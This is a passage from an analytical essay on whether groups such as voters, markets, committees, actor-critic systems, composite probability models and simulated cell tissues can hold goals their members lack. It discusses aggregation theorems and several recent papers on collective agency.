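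The table proves it for three members. The claims "p", "q" and "not both p and q" have two supporters each. A rule that ignores names and treats claims alike must therefore accept all three or none. If the group accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "p and q", since it has rejected "not both p and q". But "p and q" implies "p", which it has also rejected.

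Mongin (2018) describes this result in *Judgment Aggregation* as the first of many impossibility theorems. It resembles Arrow's theorem but concerns judgements instead of preferences. List and Pettit (2004) compare the two in a companion paper.

Groups can avoid the problem by giving up one of the requirements. They can appoint a leader whose views count as the group's, or discuss the question until their views converge. They can require a larger majority, although in the table any threshold above two thirds leaves the group with no view on any of the claims. Or they can treat some claims as premises, vote only on those, and accept what follows.

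A group that votes on premises and then draws the conclusion that follows can reach one that none of its members accept. In List and Pettit's example, three employees own a company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is worthwhile if and only if the danger is serious, the guard would work, and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different one of these claims, so all three oppose the sacrifice, but each claim still has a majority of two to one. If the company votes on the claims and acts on the results, it will give up the pay rise and buy the guard.

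The company isn't necessarily wiser than its members. Suppose each claim starts with an even chance of being true, and each employee is independently right about each claim 70 per cent of the time. A two-to-one vote for a claim then makes it 70 per cent likely to be true. The chance that all three claims are true is only 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent, so the employees would be right to object.

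The same thing can happen gradually. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to spend less on everything else. Most members may oppose that, but the party can keep its earlier promises without borrowing only if it does so. Its policy then depends on its earlier decisions as well as on what its members currently want.

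### Markets that don't act like a consumer

Markets can behave unlike any single consumer, even though nobody votes and every trade is voluntary. Suppose one person owns 60 apples and likes servings of two apples and one pear. Another owns 60 pears and likes servings of one apple and two pears. Each person's utility is the number of complete servings they get.

If apples and pears both cost 1, each person has 60 to spend and a serving costs 3, so each buys 20 servings. Together they want 60 apples and 60 pears, which is what they own. If the price of apples doubles, the apple owner has 120 to spend and her servings cost 5, so she buys 24. The pear owner still has 60, but his servings now cost 4, so he buys 15. Together they now want 63 apples and 54 pears.

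The pair therefore want more apples after apples become more expensive. No single consumer with a utility function and the same total wealth would make both choices. At the old prices, 63 apples and 54 pears would have cost only 117 of the 120 available, so a single consumer who chose 60 of each must prefer that bundle to 63 apples and 54 pears. At the new prices, the pair could still afford 60 of each but chose 63 apples and 54 pears.

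This happens because the higher price makes the apple owner richer, and she spends a larger share of her money on apples than the other person does. If the two pooled their fruit and split its value equally whatever the prices, the higher price would reduce their demand for apples from 60 to 58.5, and they would act like a single consumer. So the same two people, with the same tastes and total wealth, can form a group with or without a utility function, depending on who owns what. Someone who holds that the whole's goal is a function of the parts' goals could treat wealth as a weight, but the weights would then change whenever prices did.

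How strange can a market's behaviour be? Economists describe it using excess demand, the amount of a good that people want at given prices minus the amount they own. Sonnenschein (1972), in *Market Excess Demand Functions*, proved that over some range of prices, the excess demand for a good can follow any polynomial, a type of curve that can rise and fall as many times as we like. Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu extended this into what economists call the Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem. If there are at least as many consumers as goods, and no price is close to zero, then total excess demand only has to meet three restrictions:

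- Small changes in prices cause small changes in demand.
- Multiplying all prices by the same number changes nothing.
- The total value of excess demand is zero, because people pay for what they buy with what they sell. Economists call this Walras' law. In the example, the pair want 3 extra apples worth 2 each and 6 fewer pears worth 1 each.

For any pattern that meets these restrictions, there is some set of utility-maximising consumers who would produce it. The economist Quah draws the usual lesson that utility maximisation alone imposes little structure on the total. But the proofs choose the consumers' tastes and possessions to fit the pattern, so they don't show how a typical market behaves. We can predict markets better if we know more about how tastes and incomes are distributed.

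The economist W. M. Gorman worked out when a market acts like a single consumer however income is distributed. At any given prices, everyone must spend an extra pound in the same way. In symbols, person i's demand for a good must have the form

xᵢ = aᵢ(p) + b(p) × mᵢ,

where p stands for the prices and mᵢ for the person's income. The term aᵢ can differ between people, so one person can always drink three more coffees than another, but b must be the same for everyone. When we add up the demands, only total income matters, and moving a pound from one person to another changes nothing. The fruit owners fail this condition, because at equal prices the apple owner spends two thirds of an extra pound on apples and the pear owner spends one third. Real households fail it too, since poor households usually spend more of an extra pound on food than rich ones.

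### Committees that need everyone's consent

Others can exploit Condorcet's voters as a group, but *Why Subagents?* argues that a group can lack a utility function without being exploitable. Its main example is a two-member committee that changes its pizza order only if both members agree. One member wants pepperoni, whatever else is on the pizza, and the other wants mushrooms.

The committee refuses to swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one. It would swap either for a pizza with both toppings. Its preferences are therefore incomplete, since it doesn't rank pepperoni against mushroom and isn't indifferent between them.

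No trader can take this committee through a series of swaps that ends with its original pizza, minus a fee that every member cares about. Such a series would leave every member worse off, so at least one swap would have to make some member worse off, and that member would veto it.

The essay also claims that any preferences over a finite number of options match those of some committee of this kind, as long as they contain no cycles. For example, someone might prefer New York to Boston after coming from Washington, and Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. These preferences are consistent if we treat "New York via Washington" and "New York via Philadelphia" as different states. Markets have a similar hidden state, the distribution of wealth, so they can react differently to the same prices depending on what happened before. But the result only concerns behaviour, so a traveller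 who acts like a committee isn't necessarily made up of several agents.

Four years later, Wentworth retracted part of the argument. Wentworth and Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that the members of such a committee can usually do better by making a contract that gives the committee a complete ranking. They credit the idea to someone they call Nate. In their example, two people called John and David share a pizza and value three of the toppings as follows:

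| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so the committee can never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. It can if they both give up these vetoes.

Whether both gain depends on how often each swap is available. Suppose that on 10 of 40 evenings they start with mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and on the other 30 they start with anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. With both vetoes in place, David's total utility is 100 and John's is 50. If both give up their vetoes, John gets 100 but David gets only 90, so David wouldn't sign.

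The solution is to randomise the contract. John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his with a probability of one third, decided when they sign. On average, 10 mushroom pizzas become anchovy and 10 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni. The net effect is that 10 mushroom pizzas become pepperoni, which raises each person's expected utility by 10.

Wentworth and Lorell claim that this works whenever a committee prefers B to A but can't rank some third option C against either of them. They also claim that without such a trio of options, the committee's choices already fit a utility function. So if the members can make any contract they like and the bargaining doesn't break down, they should keep making contracts until the committee maximises a single utility function.

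They present this argument as a sketch, not a rigorous proof, and point out several gaps. John and David must agree about which offers are likely, and they plan ahead when they write the contract but not when they trade. Someone who planned ahead while trading might accept a mushroom pizza they dislike because a vegetarian will soon offer something better for it. The argument would then need to use each pizza's trade value.

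A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* objects that the argument covers only one way to act on incomplete preferences, in which members judge each trade separately and veto any that makes them worse off. John and David could instead vote on whole plans. If they knew they would be offered anchovy for their mushroom pizza and then pepperoni for the anchovy, they would both agree to the two swaps, without deciding whether anchovy is better than pepperoni.

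The objection seems right, but it may matter less for predicting what groups do. If the members know how likely each offer is and can randomise between plans, Critch's proof applies, so any plan on the Pareto frontier maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. An observer who saw only that plan could describe the group as a maximiser, although its members might have chosen another plan that weighted their utilities differently.

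The larger problem is that groups may not be able to make the contracts. Wentworth and Lorell note that most economists don't think real markets act like a single agent, but argue that if the contracts would make everyone better off, someone could earn money by arranging them. That is a fair challenge, but finding the right contract, persuading people to sign and enforcing it can easily cost more than the contract gains. Ngo's worries about lying and broken promises apply here too. However, Wentworth and Lorell suggest that evolution could have a similar effect to a contract by adjusting an agent's preferences in advance.

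### Why none of this produces a taste in novels

Suppose again that all of a reader's cells are indifferent between two novels. If they voted, they would tie. If they were consumers, they would buy whichever novel was cheaper, and if they were a committee, no member would gain from swapping one novel for the other. Such groups can be inconsistent, indecisive or easy to exploit in ways their members aren't, but they still choose among things their members already care about.

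The discursive dilemma comes closer to a real mismatch, because the company can adopt a policy that all its owners oppose. But the owners all understand the policy and have opinions about the reasons for it. A white blood cell has no opinions about the reasons for preferring one novel to another, so a vote on the premises would have no opinions to combine.

Arrow's conditions leave a gap that Harsanyi's don't. The third condition applies only when every member strictly prefers one option to another, so it doesn't cover two novels between which all the cells are indifferent. If we drop that condition, a group can meet the other four by using a fixed ranking that ignores its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this an imposed rule and regards it as degenerate, which it would be in an election. But if selection or learning sets a body's goal, we would expect roughly this kind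 of ranking, imposed by something other than the cells' preferences. Arrow's framework allows such a ranking but can't explain where it comes from.

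## Mathematical models of agents made of agents

The theorems so far show what a group can want, given what its members want. We can also start from the group's behaviour, look for a single goal that predicts it, and compare that goal with the members' goals. This method doesn't assume that any member has the group's goal, and in at least one simple system none does.

### A test for when a group is one agent

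*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) makes this method precise with causal models. A causal model lists variables and a rule for how each depends on the others, so we can use it to work out what would happen if someone changed a rule.

Suppose we have a detailed model of a group, in which each member makes its own decisions, and a simple model that replaces the group with one agent. We also have a way to translate from the detailed model to the simple one. We can change something in the detailed model, run it, and translate the result, or we can translate the change first and then run the simple model. If both methods always give the same answer, the simple model is a valid abstraction of the detailed one. The group counts as a collective agent if the single agent in a valid abstraction maximises some utility function.

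This resembles Dennett's test but is stricter, because the simple model's predictions must stay correct when someone interferes with the group.

In this framework, an agent is something whose decision rule adapts so that, whatever the rest of the model is like, the rule serves the agent's utility function at least as well as any other available rule. Every rule meets this condition if the utility function gives all outcomes the same number, so Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if its rule differs between at least two sets of circumstances.

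### An actor and a critic

Their main example is the actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to more reward. An actor-critic system has two parts, a critic that predicts how much reward each action will bring and an actor that chooses an action. The actor's utility is the reward the critic predicts, and the critic's utility increases as the squared difference between the predicted and actual reward decreases.

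Neither the actor nor the critic maximises actual reward. If the critic wrongly predicted a high reward for a useless action, the actor would take that action. The critic does equally well whether it correctly predicts no reward or a large one.

Suppose there are two actions, A and B, and two states, high and low. Action A leads to the high state 20 per cent of the time, and B leads to it 90 per cent of the time. The system then receives a reward of 1 with a probability of 0.7 in the high state and 0.1 in the low state. To minimise its expected error, the critic predicts

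- 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22 for A
- 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64 for B

so the actor chooses B. If someone swaps the probabilities of reward in the two states, the predictions become 0.58 for A and 0.16 for B, and the actor switches to A.

A single agent that maximised actual reward would have made the same choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for any values of these probabilities, so a simple model with one reward-maximising agent is a valid abstraction of the pair. Zachary Kenton and colleagues had suggested this description in 2023 without arguing for it. The single-agent model also explains how the system as a whole can steer towards the states that bring reward, even though a standard method for reading incentives off a causal diagram implies that neither the actor nor the critic has any incentive to influence the state.

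The pair also violates Pareto indifference. If the critic predicts a reward of 0.5, the actor's utility is 0.5 and the critic's squared error is 0.25 whether the actual reward is 1 or 0. Both parts are therefore indifferent between the two outcomes, but the pair, considered as a reward maximiser, prefers a reward of 1. So no weighted sum of the two parts' utilities gives the pair's goal.

The actor seeks to increase a quantity that is only a prediction. The critic's utility depends on the actual reward, but the critic doesn't seek more of it. Connecting the two produces a system that seeks more actual reward. This is good evidence that a goal can come from how the parts interact. However, engineers chose these connections because they wanted a system that maximises reward, so the design history also matters.

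If someone fixed the critic's predictions at 0.5 for both actions, the actor would have no basis for choosing the more rewarding one. The simple model can't predict this because it doesn't include a critic.

The proof also assumes that the critic predicts correctly for both actions, including the one the actor doesn't take. Suppose the critic instead predicts 0.22 for A and 0 for B. The actor takes A, where the prediction is correct, and never finds out that B is better. Neither part can do better by changing on its own, but the pair gets an average reward of 0.22 when it could get 0.64. Real systems reduce this problem by sometimes trying actions that look worse.

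The pair has a new attitude to actual reward, but the subject of its goal isn't really new, because actual reward already appears in the critic's utility function. A weighted sum could not produce this new attitude, though a taste in novels would require much more.

### Members with fixed rules, and members with the same goal

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that some groups can't be non-trivial agents. The result applies when each member has a rule that stays the same whatever happens to the other rules in the model. It also requires that every situation in the simple model corresponds to some possible change in the detailed one, and that the translation between the models never merges different inputs to the group's decision.

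Each situation in the simple model results from some change to the detailed model. The members' rules are the same after every such change, so the members always respond to a given input in the same way. Since the translation keeps the inputs distinct, the single agent in the simple model does too. Its rule never changes, so it is trivial.

The requirement about inputs prevents false alarms. Suppose a shop opens every Saturday and never on Sunday, but the simple model records only that it is the weekend. If customers start coming mostly on Saturdays, they will find the shop open more often at weekends, and the simple model will show a change in the shop's behaviour even though the shop is following the same rule.

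A fixed rule can still produce varied behaviour. A proportional thermostat runs its heater harder when the room is colder, but it would keep doing this even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. By this standard, it is only a trivial agent, and so is a pair of such thermostats, even though the room they share passes the looser behavioural test. A white blood cell would also be trivial if its responses to chemicals were fixed. Natural selection could still change those responses over many generations, so the lineage could adapt even though the cell could not.

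The result doesn't cover members that do adapt, and these may fail to form one agent even if they share a goal. In another of the paper's examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each gets a utility of 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and 0 if their choices differ. If both choose 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent in control of both choices would always choose 1 for both. The pair therefore doesn't count as one agent with the shared utility function.

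If each agent instead expects the other to adapt to its choice, both choose 1, and the pair does count as one agent. This is a difficulty for the view that the whole's goal is a function of the parts' goals. The two agents share the same goal in both versions, so any sensible weighted sum would give the pair that goal too, but whether the pair pursues it depends on how the agents reason about each other.

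### Five countries and a thousand citizens

Most groups will fit a single-agent model only approximately, so it would be useful to measure how well they fit. Jørgensen and colleagues try this in a simulation of 1,000 citizens divided between five countries, each of which votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

aq − bq² − dQ²,

where q is the pollution of the citizen's own country, Q is the total for all five, and a, b and d vary between citizens. We can read the first two terms as the benefits of industry, which eventually run out, and the last as the harm from pollution.

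The simple model replaces the citizens of each country with one agent whose utility function has the same form as theirs. The experimenters reduced the citizens' values of a by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might. They then trained a neural network on 1,000 sets of these changes to predict how they would alter the countries' utility functions, and tested it on 500 new sets. For comparison, they calculated the error from predicting that pollution would stay at its original level.

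| How each country decides | Error with countries as agents | Error when predicting no change |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

These are average absolute errors in pollution, added up over the five countries. For scale, total pollution would be about 8 if every citizen had average values of a, b and d.

Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves method, citizens report their utility functions, and a system of payments makes honest reporting their best choice. The country then chooses the level of pollution that maximises the sum of the reported utilities, which is Harsanyi's formula with equal weights. Adding functions of the form aq − bq² − dQ² gives another function of that form, so each country is exactly the kind of agent that the simple model assumes. The method's success is therefore unsurprising, and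 the small remaining error comes from the neural network.

The median vote is a more informative case, because nobody designed it to maximise a sum. Treating the countries as agents still reduces the error by 89 per cent. A country that votes this way acts like its median citizen. However, a tax can change who the median citizen is, and this may explain why the fit is slightly worse.

With a random dictator, one randomly chosen citizen decides for the whole country, and the single-agent model does 9 per cent worse than predicting no change. The model fails because it can't predict whose goal the country will pursue. Once the dictator is drawn, though, the country consistently pursues that citizen's goal. So the result shows that the country's goal can change with each draw, not that the country has no goal.

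The comparison is also a weak test, because it assumes that nobody responds to the changes. A network that predicted pollution directly, without utility functions, might have done as well as the model with agents. Showing that the countries are agents, and not merely predictable, would require comparing the two models. The simulation does work as a proof of concept, which is how Jørgensen and colleagues present it.

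The experiment couldn't have found that a country cares about something its citizens don't, because the experimenters assumed from the start that countries care about pollution in the same form as citizens do, and only estimated the numbers. They point out that nothing guarantees this form is right for a given voting method.

### Agents as probabilities

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) instead represent an agent by a probability for each possible outcome, with higher probabilities for outcomes that the agent favours and tends to bring about. They define the agent's utility for an outcome as the logarithm of that outcome's probability, because training pushes language models to maximise the logarithm of the probability they give to real text.

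To combine n agents, we take a weighted geometric average of their probabilities:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z.

The weights β₁ to βₙ add up to 1, and dividing by Z makes the probabilities of all the outcomes add up to 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum of the members' utilities, minus a constant. So this is Harsanyi's formula with an extra step that turns the composite's utilities back into probabilities.

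The composite is then the same type of thing as its members, as Kulveit's first condition requires, and can be a member of a larger composite. Combining two members first and then adding a third gives the same result as combining all three at once, provided the weights match.

Does a member benefit from joining? Lee and colleagues compare the member's expected utility when outcomes follow the composite's probabilities with its expected utility when they follow its own:

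gain = Σ P(o) log Pᵢ(o) − Σ Pᵢ(o) log Pᵢ(o).

The paper's appendix shows how to construct groups in which every member gains. The table below applies this method to two members, with drinks added to make it easier to follow. Both usually choose tea, but the first sometimes chooses coffee and the second sometimes chooses cocoa. The last two columns combine the two members with equal weights.

| Outcome | Member 1 | Member 2 | Geometric average | Ordinary average |
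|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.978 | 0.899 |
| Coffee | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.0505 |
| Cocoa | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.011 | 0.0505 |

To get the geometric average for coffee, we take the square root of 0.1 × 0.001, which is 0.01. The same calculation gives 0.01 for cocoa and 0.899 for tea. These add up to 0.919, so we divide each by 0.919.

With natural logarithms, each member's expected utility is −0.333 on its own and −0.204 in the geometric composite, a gain of about 0.13. Each member almost rules out the other's second choice, and the geometric average gives a low probability to any option that either member almost rules out. Each member therefore loses most of its chance of its second choice, but this leaves more probability for tea, the favourite of both.

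### Why everyone can't gain with two outcomes

With only two outcomes, the composite can't favour a shared favourite more strongly than both members do. Let xᵢ be the probability that member i gives to the first outcome, and let x be the composite's probability for it. If there are two members with different probabilities, x always lies between them. The gain formula simplifies to

gain = (x − xᵢ) × log(xᵢ / (1 − xᵢ)).

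The logarithm is positive if the member favours the first outcome and negative if it favours the second. So a member gains only if the composite favours the same outcome more strongly than the member does.

For example, suppose two members give the first outcome probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9. With equal weights, the composite gives it 0.786. The first member gains 0.075 because the composite gives that outcome a higher probability than it did, while the second loses 0.25 because the composite gives it a lower one. If the members' probabilities are 0.2 and 0.9, the composite gives 0.6 and both members lose. With three outcomes, the composite in the table could give tea 0.978, which is more than either member gave it.

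An ordinary average doesn't allow everyone to gain however many outcomes there are. In the table, it leaves each member with an expected utility of −0.561, much worse than acting alone. Lee and colleagues prove the general result by rewriting the gain as

gain = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − D(P, Pᵢ).

H is the entropy of a set of probabilities, which measures how spread out they are. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the composite's probabilities are from the member's and is never negative. So a member gains only if the composite's entropy is lower than the member's by more than D. In the geometric case in the table, entropy falls by 0.213, from 0.333 to 0.120. Subtracting the divergence of 0.084 leaves a gain of 0.129.

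When members assign different probabilities, the ordinary average of those probabilities always has more entropy than the members' distributions have on average. The weighted average of the members' gains is therefore negative, so at least one member must lose. Picking a member at random and letting it decide gives the same probabilities, as it did in the countries with random dictators.

Even geometric averaging doesn't work for every group. If each member strongly favours a different outcome, there may be no set of positive weights that benefits them all. Members that are almost identical also can't all gain, except in some special cases. And when a composite benefits one of its members, it may still harm the agents that make up that member.

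### How much the gains mean

By its own utility function, a member in the table would do best by always choosing tea, which is worth −0.106. Joining the composite gives it −0.204, which is a gain only because it started by choosing coffee or cocoa a tenth of the time. A member can't switch to always choosing tea on its own in this model, because the same probabilities define both what it does and what it values. If it always chose tea, it would be a different agent with different values. I would therefore treat the result as an account of when probabilities reinforce each other, not as proof that real agents would want to merge.

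Lee and colleagues also prove that we can split any agent that gives every outcome some probability into any number of distinct members, provided at least two have positive weight. For example, a composite that chooses heads or tails with equal probability could have members that choose heads with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, 0.6 and 0.4, or infinitely many other pairs. We can therefore infer very little about the members' goals from the composite's goal.

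The paper applies the model to the Waluigi effect, in which training a language model to be helpful can make hostile behaviour easier to elicit. We can treat the language model as a composite of characters. If a helpful character gains weight but the overall behaviour stays nearly the same, then either an opposing character must also gain weight or other characters that pull in the helpful direction must lose it. Similarly, if two people push a car from opposite ends and one starts pushing harder, the car stays still only if the other does too.

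That conclusion follows from the assumptions, but it depends mainly on the assumption that behaviour hardly changes. This is reasonable for training methods that penalise large departures from the original model, but not if the training makes the model much more helpful. Lee and colleagues also say that the characters are components of a probability model and may not match anything identifiable inside a real network.

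The model takes the list of outcomes as given, so it doesn't explain how new goals arise. If every member assigns equal probabilities to two novels, the composite does too. Small preferences also don't add up to a large one. The ratio between the composite's probabilities for two outcomes is a weighted geometric average of the members' ratios, so it can't be more extreme than the most extreme member's. If each of a billion cells favoured one novel by one part in a million, the reader would favour it by the same amount.

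### Coalitional agency

Ngo, who co-wrote the paper on averaged probabilities, has also proposed coalitional agency, a less formal model in which the parts compete. He arrives at it partly through active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which the brain constantly predicts what it will sense. When a prediction is wrong, the brain can revise it or act to make it true. A goal is a prediction that resists revision, so someone who is cold but rigidly expects to be warm will put on a coat.

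Ngo likes this theory because it explains beliefs and goals in the same way, but he thinks it does not account for conflict between goals inside one agent. He defines a component as a cluster of beliefs and goals that are roughly consistent with each other. Components can range from someone's beliefs and desires about a single object to a whole ideology, and they are smaller when the standard of consistency is stricter.

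The usual way to combine conflicting predictions is to average them, giving more weight to the more confident ones. But components can then gain by exaggerating. For example, a controller might set the room to the average of the setpoints reported by the three thermostats, whose true setpoints are 19, 21 and 26 degrees. Honest reports give 22 degrees. If the third thermostat reports 38 instead, the average is 26, its true setpoint. The other two then have a reason to report lower numbers, and soon the reports contain little information about the true setpoints.

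With the median, honest reports give 21 degrees, and the third thermostat gains nothing by reporting 38. Economists call a procedure incentive-compatible if each participant does best by being honest. Real thermostats don't lie, but Ngo expects any component that can learn from experience to discover tactics for winning conflicts, so he wants procedures that remain reliable when this happens. He suggests a different one for each part of a decision:

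- **Prediction markets for beliefs.** Components trade shares that pay 1 if some event happens. A component that thinks rain is 80 per cent likely expects to profit by buying shares in rain at any price below 0.80, and expects to lose by paying more. The price then serves as the composite's belief. Components that predict well become richer and gain influence, much as in Critch's result on shifting weights, which Ngo takes as evidence for this part of the proposal.
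- **Auctions for plans.** A component can profit from predicting one part of a plan, but to carry out a plan it needs control over many actions at once. So components bid for the right to carry out their plans, and the winner receives whatever reward follows. A component that expects a reward of 10 loses on average if it wins with a bid of more than 10, so it has no reason to exaggerate how good its plan is. It may still bid less than 10.
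- **Voting for values.** A market needs some event to decide who was right, and there is no such event for disagreements about what to value. Ngo suggests a random ballot, in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. A vote matters only if the draw selects it, and in that case the voter gets whatever it named, so each component does best by naming its favourite.

The random ballot avoids Arrow's theorem because it produces probabilities instead of a ranking. Ngo also likes it because it encourages components to make deals. Suppose two components each have half the votes. Option A is worth 1 to the first and 0 to the second, B is worth 0 to the first and 1 to the second, and C is worth 0.6 to both. Each component gets 0.5 on average if they vote for their favourites, but 0.6 if they agree to vote for C.

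But once components can make deals, honesty may no longer be their best strategy. Ngo concedes that they would have an incentive to start with extreme positions so that others offer them more. They also have an incentive to break the deals. If the first component breaks the agreement and votes for A, it expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, while the second expects only 0.3. The second component could gain in the same way, so without enforcement both will vote for their favourites again and expect 0.5 each. Ngo's objections to weighted sums therefore seem to apply to his own voting procedure whenever components need a compromise.

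There is also some tension with his other work. Without deals, a random ballot is a random dictatorship. If members sometimes vote for their second choices, this has the same effect as an ordinary average of probabilities. Lee and colleagues show that this kind of average always leaves someone worse off by their measure, and they call such composites inherently unstable.

### What remains a conjecture

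Markets, auctions and votes are all well studied, but nobody has shown that agents would combine them in this way. Ngo's coalitional agency hypothesis holds that utility maximisers who bargained ideally over how to make decisions together would often settle on something like his system. This result would be useful because a decision procedure doesn't normally have beliefs or goals of its own, but in this system we could treat the market prices as the composite's beliefs and the outcomes of its votes as its goals. Ngo offers no proof, and calls the work vague and tentative.

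One critic considers it unnecessary to model an agent as made of other agents. An ordinary agent could consult other agents, real or imagined, and do whatever their coalition would endorse. It would then act like a coalition without being made of one, so we could study how a single agent should choose whom to listen to. That seems right for designing an agent, but it doesn't help explain animals or companies, which already have parts with their own goals.

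The same critic suggests replacing the vote with another market. In one version of expected utility theory, each event has two numbers, a probability and a measure of how much it should happen, and dividing the second by the first gives the event's expected utility. A second market could then combine values the way the first combines beliefs. But bets in the second market could be settled only by what the coalition eventually decides to value, which the critic admits is partly circular.

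Coalitional agency doesn't explain goals about new subjects either, because its components vote on options they already value. Ngo observes that agents describe their goals using the same concepts as their beliefs, so learning new concepts can change their goals. This could help explain how an agent acquires a goal about something it previously had no concept of. But in his account the new concepts come from learning, and the markets, auctions and votes only settle disputes between components that already have them.

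### Options that only the group has

Even if combining goals doesn't produce new subjects, combining abilities can make new outcomes achievable. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames make this easy to see. Each is a table with a row for each option the agent has, a column for each way the rest of the world could be, and the resulting state of the world in each cell. An agent can ensure an outcome if some row leads to it in every column.

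Suppose a safe opens only if two people turn their keys at the same time. In the first person's table, the second person's choice is part of the rest of the world. In one column the second person doesn't turn their key, so none of the first person's choices opens the safe in every column. The same is true for the second person. The pair's table has a row for each combination of their choices, and in the row where both turn their keys, the safe always opens (assuming nothing else can jam it). The pair can therefore ensure an outcome that neither person can ensure alone.

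For example, a body can turn a page, although none of its muscle cells can. However, a frame contains no utility function, so it can show that a group of cells is able to read a novel but not why the group would want to. Someone also has to list the possible states of the world before filling in the table.

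## Simulated cells that come to hold a body-level target

In *The scaling of goals from cellular to anatomical homeostasis*, Pio-Lopez, Bischof and colleagues (2023) tested Levin's idea that large goals grow out of small ones. They simulated a tissue made of cells that start out only keeping themselves alive, which takes energy. After 250 generations of selection, the tissue could arrange itself into three stripes and repair them after damage. The methods section shows that the programmers had built the stripes into the simulation from the start, though the paper presents the result as the cells' metabolic goals scaling up into a goal for the tissue.

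### The French flag problem

The cells of an early embryo are much alike, yet they have to become different tissues in the right places. The biologist Lewis Wolpert illustrated this problem by asking how a sheet of identical cells could turn blue on the left, white in the middle and red on the right, like a flag, if no cell can sense the whole sheet. One answer is a morphogen, a chemical whose concentration varies across the sheet and determines what each cell becomes.

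In the simulation, a cell is blue if it holds more than 10 units of morphogen, white if it holds between 5 and 10, and red if it holds less than 5. The tissue is a flat grid with a fixed number of cells (the reported percentages fit a total of 81), and they all start blue.

Every cell contains a copy of the same neural network, which stands in for its genes. Apart from a constant, the network's inputs are:

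- the cell's morphogen level
- its energy, stress and colour, with the values for energy, stress and colour one step earlier
- how much the cell resembles its neighbours
- the size of the connected patch of same-coloured cells it belongs to
- how far that size is from a third of the tissue, which is the size of one stripe

The network's outputs set how much morphogen the cell sends to its neighbours and how far it opens its gap junctions, the channels between cells. Two other molecules can pass between cells. One raises the "stress" level of the sender and its neighbours, and the other lowers it. The program gives stress no effect on a cell's colour, but a use for it may evolve.

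Each cell starts with 70 units of energy, loses 0.8 per step, uses 0.25 to change colour, and dies if it runs out. Without new energy it would last fewer than 90 steps. Cells don't pass energy to each other, but at every step the program gives each cell energy in proportion to how closely its stripe matches the flag. The energy a cell receives therefore depends on distant cells as well as on its own colour.

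The neural networks evolve in generations of 350. Each network gets 100 steps to develop a tissue, and its score is the percentage of cells with the right colour.

### What the tissue could do

The paper concentrates on one evolved tissue, in which little happens for the first 50 steps. Stress then rises in the two thirds of the tissue that have to change colour, and falls as the stripes form. By step 90, only four cells are the wrong colour.

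| Test | Match to the flag in the featured run | Average of 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Normal development | 95.1% | 94.4% |
| After 1,000 steps | 96.3% | 87.7% |
| Stress held at zero | 82.8% at step 90 | 67.3% |

To test repair, the experimenters turned two columns of the red stripe white at step 110. The tissue corrected them within ten steps, although a few blue cells appeared in the white stripe. At step 200 it again matched 95.1 per cent of the flag. When the experimenters turned the whole red stripe white, the tissue died.

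With stress held at zero, the cells in the red stripe died at step 99. The average of 67.3 per cent is about what we would expect if the red stripe was dead and the other two were right. Of ten evolved tissues that scored above 90 per cent, only this one, which the paper features, depended on stress signals. Three of the ten did better without them.

### Where the flag came from

The simulation uses the flag in three ways. The score that determines which networks survive depends on whether the colour at each place matches the flag. The energy cells receive depends on how closely each stripe matches it. One of the network's inputs compares the size of the cell's patch with that of a finished stripe.

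Energy rewards seem to guide much of the development. All the cells start blue and run the same network, so at first little distinguishes them except how much energy they receive and whether they are at an edge. Cells in the blue third are already the right colour and receive energy for it. Cells elsewhere lose energy, and the paper reports that cells become stressed at a specific energy level. The energy supply thus gives each cell information about the flag at its own position.

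Pio-Lopez and colleagues' own analysis fits this. They measured how much a cell's energy helps to predict its next colour beyond what its past colours predict, and did the same in the other direction. The influence of energy on colour peaked first, at about step 55. They call this top-down information, which seems right, although the top here is a formula that the programmers wrote.

They also changed the target pattern at step 60, halfway through development. The ten tissues reached 74 per cent of the new pattern on average, although evolution had never prepared them for it. If the tissues were following the new target, they must have been getting it from outside. It is hard to tell how much of the 74 per cent came from following the new target, because the old and new patterns may overlap and the program replaced dead cells with white ones. The tissue that relied on stress scored 89 per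 cent, against an average of 73 for the other nine, but one tissue is too few to show that stress was the reason.

The simulation shows that cells which regulate only their own energy can together pursue a tissue-level goal, but not that this goal comes from the cells' own goals. Similarly, a bricklayer who only wants wages will help build a bridge if her wages depend on it. Her wish for money explains why she works, but whoever set the wages chose what she builds. Of the three candidate answers, this simulation best fits the one in which selection sets the goal and the parts serve as means.

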